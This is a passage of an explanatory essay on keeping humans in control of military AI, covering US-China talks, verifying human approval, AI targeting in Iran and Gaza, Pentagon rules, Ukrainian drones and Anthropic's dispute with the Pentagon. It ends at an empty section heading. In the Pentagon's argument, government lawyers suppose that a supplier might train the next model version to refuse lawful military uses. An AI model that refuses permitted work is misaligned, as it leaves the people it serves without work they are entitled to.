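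In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The last three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in nuclear decisions, so they probably objected to something other than that principle. The resolution covered the whole command and communications system, not just the launch order, and most of its supporters have no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power may be willing to announce its own restraint but not want other countries to set the terms.

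### The reasons governments give

China says it wants human control mainly because of the danger of miscalculation. In a 2021 position paper quoted by War on the Rocks, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine trust between states. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could escalate conflicts and that weapons should stay under human control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China also says nobody should use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, by which it means restrictions such as those the US places on advanced chips.

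American officials speak more about transparency. Before the September summit, Bessent said moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. After Shenzhen, he said human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and added in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

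These preferences fit each country's position. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A sweeping principle of human control might slow the leader more than the follower, while an incident channel leaves the leader free to continue. Both governments may still be sincere about accidents, but their choice of words is weak evidence of how much they fear them.

Both governments also describe AI as a source of military advantage. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and pointed to AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. A few days later, China's president talked about human control during a visit to Washington.

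### Cheap promises or first steps

Governments may agree to limits only where they give up little by doing so. If so, they would promise to keep humans in decisions that no commander wants to automate, and support would shrink as a text came closer to restricting weapons they are buying. The Lima statement fits this reading, since neither government was known to want a machine to order a nuclear strike. So does the Shenzhen understanding, if it covers only the launch of major operations. The summits fit too, though less clearly, because a new American administration with little enthusiasm for international rules took office between the second and the third.

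The vote on nuclear command is hard to explain by military disadvantage alone. Britain, France and the United States had already accepted most of the disadvantage of restraint when they made their promise in 2022, yet they voted no. The year of diplomacy before Lima is also hard to explain if the promise meant giving up nothing. Governments may agree to a limit only when the military disadvantage is small, but they also care about who proposes it, whether it sets a precedent and what they might get for it in a bargain.

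On a more hopeful reading, narrow promises lead to wider ones, because governments get used to a principle where it is easy to accept and their officials come to know each other. The Cold War offers some support for this. The 1963 hotline eventually led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, which governments extended to cyber incidents in 2013. The American-Chinese texts have also moved from nuclear use in 2024 to major military operations in 2026.

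But the wider promise is less formal. Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, whereas the wider one rests on an interview. It also isn't clear that the earlier promise led to the later one, because a new danger seems to have restarted the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly.

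The first reading explains more of this evidence. That judgment could change quickly if both governments published the same sentence about a decision their armed forces actually want to automate.

Commentators disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for that. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange views regularly on matters such as testing models before release, without bargaining or even seeking shared norms. They follow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in suggesting that the two countries act in "parallel", so that neither adopts a safeguard only because the other does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and modestly constrain American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations and autonomous escalation.

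The parallel approach suits decisions in which each side has reason to keep a human whatever the other does. It can't do much when that reason depends on what the other side does, because each government then needs a promise from its rival and some reason to believe it. MacCarthy and Schonander might answer that the two countries don't yet trust each other enough for such promises, and they accept that red lines could come later.

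Even technical talks can fail for ordinary reasons, such as mismatched delegations. At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit, contains the most specific public proposals for the two governments. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each describe what the two countries could do. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and the dialogue's work helps inform official talks.

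Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang wanted explicit red lines prohibiting AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, a defensive program responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Over a hotline, a government could at least say that it was still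 investigating, or that the operation was accidental or unauthorised.

Jiang's most useful proposal may be that the two countries agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. American and Chinese experts had already given different definitions in 2024. The problem goes beyond these two countries. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about states' positions or about what they mean by human control, or even by a human in or on the loop.

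These proposals would test the two readings better than anything the governments have signed. Few generals would want software to attack a rival's nuclear command unasked, so governments would still give up fairly little by promising to prevent that. But they would give up some military advantage by limiting software attacks on infrastructure, especially if reviewers had to approve each step of an intrusion and not just its start. In Lima, Biden raised deep concerns about continuing Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure, which suggests that access to such networks has military value.

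Sisson's rule depends heavily on the word "initiate". An officer could authorise a campaign in January and leave AI agents to choose when and how to break into power stations until June. A human would have initiated the campaign, but without knowing what the agents would later do.

The rule could also make an accident more dangerous. Suppose both governments promise that only a person can start an attack on nuclear command. If American software then breaks into a Chinese command network by mistake, Beijing has more reason to think that somebody ordered it. Governments that adopt such a rule therefore also need a working hotline.

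Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has questioned the usefulness of the existing American-Chinese hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over in minutes. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, although the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September could do some of what Jiang wanted, depending on who answers it.

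### Why human control leaves few traces

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count. New START capped deployed American and Russian strategic missiles, bombers and nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Missile silos are also visible to satellites. There is no comparable object to inspect when checking a person's role in a decision, since that role can depend on a software setting or on the system owner's procedures.

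Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sets out five principles for using AI in nuclear forces, one of which is that international agreements are difficult to verify. Verifying human control would require establishing that a person had to approve, that the system could not bypass that person, and that the person had the time and information to refuse. An inspector could confirm that approval was required without discovering whether the other two conditions were met.

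An outside observer can sometimes prove that nobody approved a particular shot. If a ship's guns respond to a new target within a tenth of a second, no officer had time to consider it. A slower response doesn't prove that someone approved the shot, because an owner who wanted to look careful could program a delay into the software.

The number of shots is more informative. Suppose a rival knows that an air-defence centre has 20 operators and that a serious review takes 30 seconds. The centre can then review at most 40 shots a minute, so if it fires 200 in a minute, at least 160 had no such review. This method needs no access to the software, but it works only for large attacks and only once the shooting has started, when the promise may no longer hold. It can't show whether anyone reviewed a single strike, such as the one that might begin a war.

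### Logs, inspections, exercises and notifications

A log could record what the screen showed, who approved the action and how long that person took. It could also show how often operators refuse. A team that approved a thousand recommendations in a row, at two seconds each, would appear not to be checking them.

The rival would need some assurance that the owner had not written the log afterwards, and cryptography can help provide it. A computer can produce a short code from each entry. Anyone with the entry can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the entry from the code. The owner hands over the codes as events happen and keeps the entries secret. Later, an inspector picks some entries at random and asks to see them. If the owner has altered an entry, its code will not match the one handed over earlier.

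Random sampling would keep the number of disclosures small. If 5% of strikes lacked approval, an inspector who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% lacked approval, the inspector would need to check about 300.

That calculation depends on the log being complete and its entries being true when the owner made them. An army could leave out its autonomous strikes, or have a program click "approve" under an officer's name. The rival could catch some omissions by comparing the log with attacks it had suffered, but a missing entry for a strike on a third country would be harder to notice. An honest log would also give away how good the owner's sensors are, which targets it thinks worth hitting and how long its officers take to decide. An enemy could use those decision times to plan how to overwhelm the officers.

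Inspectors visiting a base could count consoles and operators and check whether a weapon had a physical switch that a person must close before it fires. Hardware would be better to inspect than software because it takes longer to change. Inspectors could also compare the fingerprint of the approved software with that of the software running on a randomly chosen weapon. But somebody would have to read the approved software to know that it waited for a person, and a reader who found a flaw could use it in a war. A neutral laboratory might read it instead, if the two governments could find one they both trusted. Even then, the result would hold only for the weapons inspected, on the day of the visit.

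Exercises are the only one of these methods that could show whether people use their authority. A host could invite foreign officers to watch a drill in which the system raised a false alarm, and they would see whether the crew questioned it. But a host would rehearse or send its best crew. Observers would also learn the crew's procedures and how it tells a real attack from a false one, which an attacker would need to know to disguise a real attack. The two sides might learn more from a tabletop exercise with an invented system, though they would learn nothing about the real ones.

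Notifications require the least of governments. A government could tell its rival before it tested an autonomous weapon near a disputed border, or when it changed the level of human approval that a class of weapons required. The rival couldn't check most of these messages, but it could notice when the government's behaviour departed from them, and War on the Rocks argues that such departures can give early warning. The government would give away little secret information because it would choose the wording itself.

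A government using the incident channel after an accident has to convince its rival that nobody ordered the attack, but a government caught in a deliberate probe would also say "our AI did it." A log whose fingerprints the rival already held would be about the best evidence available. However, opening the log would also show the rival which system had failed and what had triggered the failure, and the rival might then be able to trigger it again.

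## What armed forces do in practice

A rival can seldom check whether a person really decides before a weapon fires, so armed forces keep people involved mainly when their own commanders and rulers want them there. Military practice is harder to observe than diplomats' speeches. Even after publishing new rules in 2023, the Pentagon kept quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Most public accounts come from officials and manufacturers who are proud of a system, or from insiders who think it went wrong. Hardly anyone publicises a strike that an officer cancelled, so these accounts may understate how often people stop strikes.

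### Nuclear command

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear power still requires a person to order a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help with nuclear decisions but must never make them. This practice seems to match what Biden and Xi promised in Lima.

The written American rules have become weaker, though. The 2024 ban on using AI to remove a human from the president's nuclear decisions came in guidance attached to National Security Memorandum 25. President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons but calls for a classified annex, so the ban has probably lapsed unless the annex restores it. If launch procedures stay the same without the ban, that will be good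 evidence that the armed forces have their own reasons for keeping a person involved.

In June the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Under the committee's text, software could still choose the targets and draw up the options, and a president would have a few minutes to pick one.

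### Planning and targeting in the Iran war

In conventional war, AI already does much of the work that leads up to a decision. In the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American commanders relied on Palantir's decision-support software, the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The system helps identify and rank targets, then suggests which unit should strike, from which direction and with which munition. An officer selects a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude has been part of the system since late 2024, although the Pentagon has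 since barred the company in a dispute over contract terms.

People still set the priorities, choose targets from Maven's list and approve the strikes, but they no longer have to put together the case for a target themselves. Unlike the West Point cadets, an officer who starts from the list sees the machine's advice before judging the target.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Officers could still have reviewed each target carefully at that rate, one every 86 seconds, because many can work at once. If a careful review takes one officer an hour, 125 officers working eight-hour shifts could review 1,000 targets in a day, and a large headquarters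 could find that many officers. Planners may also have studied fixed targets, such as air bases, long before the war. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviews were real without knowing how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected, and the Pentagon has published neither figure.

On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported that American investigators had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school.

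It is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. In Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". Both accounts could be true, because software that relies on an outdated map will reproduce the map's errors.

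Human review didn't take the school off the list, whatever had put it there. An officer who checked the target against the same map would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed a second source, like the one the NORAD officers had in 1980. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that some targeting experts hope more automation could help, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging oddities for a person to check.

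The Pentagon has also weakened its means of learning from such errors. In May 2026 its inspector general found that the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, a data platform for tracking it had lost its funding, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said at a congressional hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to mistaken strikes on civilians, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The absence of a proven AI error in Iran is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

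In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of American targeting doctrine that anticipates a smaller role for people. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg saw it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. It describes a human in the loop initiating actions in current practice, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces do.

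A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. How much the first statement guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical. The reply describes the present, while the doctrine's chapter on AI is about the future, so they don't strictly conflict. But a commander who reads the doctrine would have little reason to think today's arrangement is permanent.

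### Approval times in Gaza

The most specific account of how long officers take to review targets chosen by AI comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

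At that pace, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The check was a bigger problem than the pace because it only confirmed that the target was male. Reviewers could find cases where the machine had marked a woman by mistake, but not cases where it had marked the wrong man, and spending an hour on the same check would hardly have helped.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and few, and their account covers one period of the war, so it can't show how often reviews were this brief. But it does show how an army could keep a human in the loop for every strike while that person's involvement is only nominal.

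### The American rule for weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an American officer who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

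Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, though many weapons are exempt. The reviewers check that people can exercise judgment over the weapon, that it stays within the time and area its commander intends, and that it stops or asks for instructions if it can't stay within those limits. They also look at testing, training and the law.

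| What the weapon does | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen | No |
| Defends a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attack by missiles, drones or other equipment, under supervision | No |
| Defends deployed drones or uncrewed ships against equipment, under supervision | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
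| Chooses its own targets in any other way | Yes, twice |

The first row depends on what counts as a specific group. An operator may send a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks and let it pick one tank. But if the operator sets it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon chooses its own targets and needs the review.

The exemptions fit the model of two rivals fairly well. The Pentagon asks for the least scrutiny where a few seconds may decide whether a crew survives, and where the weapon attacks equipment, not people, and for the most where a weapon would search for targets on its own.

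It is less clear how much the review restrains anyone. Shortly before the 2023 update, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody wanted a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the prospect of a review led developers to keep an operator in the design, in which case the rule worked even though no full review took place. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of such waivers, in a provision listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

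The directive excludes cyber operations and systems that are not weapons. It probably doesn't cover Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. A drone that picks its own target in an empty field may need six senior approvals, while software that helps pick hundreds of targets a day needs none under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a new definition because officials still apply the current one to the drone or missile, even though warfare has shifted to software.

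Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement. Military Times still described the 2023 text as the governing rule on 16 September.

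The memorandum suggests what a new version might contain. It calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a person on the loop would meet that definition. So might a system whose results a person read the next morning before changing the settings, since the definition doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a particular attack in time.

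### Senator Kelly's bills

The Senate committee's bill would make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Liang writes that most of this text comes from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but that it includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

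The bill would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Someone can have that responsibility without having control. An officer who releases a hundred drones over a town, for example, can be responsible for every death without having chosen any of the targets. The clauses on supervision and intervention therefore matter more, because they would give the officer some means of preventing harm.

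A second Kelly proposal, written with Senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess whether AI erodes essential military skills. The experience of the Patriot crews in 2003 is one reason to make that assessment. People who have lost the skill to judge a target can't reliably tell when to refuse to fire, even if the decision is still theirs.

None of this is law. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while a Senate motion to take up the committee's version failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The Senate text also supports automation, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it relies for testing on an office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

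### The push for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy tells the armed forces to redesign how they work and fight around what current AI can do. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. On 9 January, Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

In September, Hegseth applied similar reasoning to defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days. The memo doesn't change the rules for firing, but it makes refusing a request more work than approving it, which gives busy officials a reason to approve.

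On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star command that would build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Support in Congress is uncertain because of signals from the House committee chairman (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

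The command is not proof that the Pentagon intends to remove people from decisions. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a pilot still chooses what it hits. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about scale, cost and rapid adaptation, and doesn't mention human judgment. Large numbers of cheap weapons will, however, make human approval harder to maintain, because adding drones requires either more operators or less attention to each drone.

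Development teams seem to be treating the Pentagon's softer guidelines as optional. KJZZ reports that in the GAO survey of ten AI projects, most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. A UN draft required people to verify AI-selected targets until American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed in September, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. This suggests that both countries wanted the freedom not to verify targets, though either can still choose to do so.

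### Drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine is the clearest evidence that battle pushes armies towards autonomy. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, by one estimate reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pilots steer most of these drones by video over radio links, which both sides jam, especially near the target.

One answer is to let the drone finish the attack itself. The pilot picks a target on the screen and the software locks on, so the drone can keep going if the video link is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Because a human still chooses the target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive and need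 no senior review. But nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if a civilian car drives into view.

Some drones may even look for targets after losing contact. In June 2026 the Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten "Terminator" drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves after losing communications, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A month later, Ukrainian air defence commanders examined a Russian drone that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and they concluded that it had guided itself.

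Neither case is certain. A developer benefits if people believe it has a working autonomous weapon, and commanders have reason to stress an enemy's recklessness. A drone without an antenna could also have been flying to a target that a person had programmed before launch. Still, both reports are plausible, because a drone that can recognise a tank after losing its link needs only different instructions to search for one.

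Armies have also found a way to beat jamming while keeping a human pilot. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which jammers can't affect. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Both armies accept these drawbacks, which suggests that they want drones that work under jamming rather than autonomy for its own sake, and that they will keep a pilot if that is the better way to get them.

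### China's army and the Party

China's army has much the same military reasons to automate, but it answers to a Communist Party that is unusually anxious about who controls armed force. Outsiders have little evidence of what the army does, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. They have its writings, purchases and exercises, but no strike counts or leaked approval times. China has also published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

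Chinese doctrine calls the coming form of war "intelligentised", meaning that AI shapes command as well as weapons. The army wants AI partly to decide faster than an adversary and partly because it doubts its own officers. For years Chinese military publications have criticised the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software could help such officers, but they would be the least likely to notice when it was wrong.

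The Chinese Communist Party follows Mao Zedong's principle that it "commands the gun". A political commissar serves beside the commander in most larger units, and Party committees make major decisions collectively. This arrangement is partly meant to stop any one officer from using force independently. It serves the Party's interest in control but slows decisions, which AI is supposed to speed up.

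China could use AI to move decisions upwards. If senior leaders could see a whole battle on one screen and direct units themselves, they would need less judgment from officers in the field. China could then truthfully claim that people controlled its weapons, even though fewer people could object. This is a guess about where the incentives lead, and the public evidence can't confirm it.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that some specialists worried about whether military AI was trustworthy enough to use. But US Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. Neither the articles nor the advertising shows which AI systems Chinese commanders are allowed to use.

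### What commanders want

A commander's best reason to keep people in decisions is that an unpredictable weapon may hit the commander's own side, as Patriot missiles did in 2003. That reason holds no matter what the enemy has automated. Newer AI may make weapons harder to predict. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the hearing on AI targeting, said that small changes in such a system's input can produce substantially different outputs. If a weapon keeps learning after deployment, its earlier test results may no longer apply.

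Legal responsibility gives commanders another reason to keep humans involved. Both the new targeting doctrine and Trump's memorandum make them accountable for how their forces use AI, and an officer who may have to explain a strike will want to know why it happened. But a commander who mainly fears blame may settle for nominal involvement, such as a subordinate's signature on every target. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the same hearing, told Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

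The reasons to remove people depend more on the enemy. Jamming stops a remote pilot from controlling a drone, and a massed missile attack leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. A shortage of soldiers is another reason, especially in a long war like Ukraine's, where an army that can't replace its pilots may prefer software that lets one pilot run several drones. Some of these reasons would weaken if the enemy stopped jamming or attacked more slowly.

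Commanders can often satisfy both sets of reasons without having anyone approve each shot. They can release autonomous drones only over areas with no friendly troops, limit how long the drones search and restrict them to targets, such as radars, that don't resemble anything civilian. People then exercise control before the launch rather than during the attack. These limits protect the commander's own soldiers quite well. Because civilians move, the limits protect them only if someone knows where they are at the time of the attack.

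### What rulers want

A ruler shares the commander's interest in winning but also has to worry about keeping control of the army. Machines can malfunction, or an enemy, a supplier or a disloyal minister can take them over. Trump's memorandum addresses part of this danger. It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or secretly alter AI on which American forces depend, and it calls for autonomous weapons to operate within the chain of command.

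Soldiers can escape a ruler's control too, by refusing orders that a machine would carry out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers obeyed, and a court sent Xu to prison. In August 1991 members of the Soviet Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

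A ruler's interest in keeping humans in military decisions depends on which humans the ruler trusts. Xi Jinping has purged many senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, whom the Party expelled in 2025. A leader who distrusts officers might want fewer of them between an order and its execution. The same leader would want to keep the decision to start a war and would fear any system that could start one alone. Such a leader could promise human control over nuclear weapons and major operations, but would have little reason to keep human drone pilots.

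When soldiers refuse orders, rival states may benefit even if the soldiers' own rulers dislike it. The United States was safer because most Soviet missile officers didn't act on the false alert order of the 1970s. An American president would have welcomed more such officers in the Soviet forces, but a Soviet leader who feared that officers would ignore his orders in a real war might have preferred machines.

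## AI companies as suppliers to the military

Companies that supply an army can refuse a ruler, just as soldiers can. Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company can sell its software on condition that people keep making certain decisions. In 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to such a condition. The dispute is unusually good evidence about suppliers' interests because both sides had to explain themselves in court.

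### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

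In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

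Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, and American forces still used Claude in it, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

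Hegseth made the label official on 3 March under two laws. The government had never publicly applied it to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington, D.C.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how the models fail, and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In his statement of 26 February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

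Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated. Better models would make that problem worse, so although the weapons limit could end once the models were reliable, the surveillance limit would still be needed. Anthropic also defended both limits on principle, saying that giving them up would betray the purpose its founders had created the company to serve.

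Anthropic denied that its terms gave it any power over operations. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier if it disliked the terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main objection was that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. The Pentagon and a supplier could disagree in the middle of an operation about what a ban on "autonomous warfare" covers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified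 the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael treated the executive's question as a warning.

In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A government could reasonably dislike depending on a businessman's judgment during a war, even when it agrees with him.

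Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A company that disagreed with its customer might train the next version to refuse. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the label but agreed that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability.

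These are good reasons to avoid a supplier that wants to approve operations one by one, but weaker reasons to reject a limit that the buyer knows before it signs. Limiting use only to what is lawful also ensures less human control than it may seem to, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore leaves the level of human control largely to its customer.

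### Two courts, two designations

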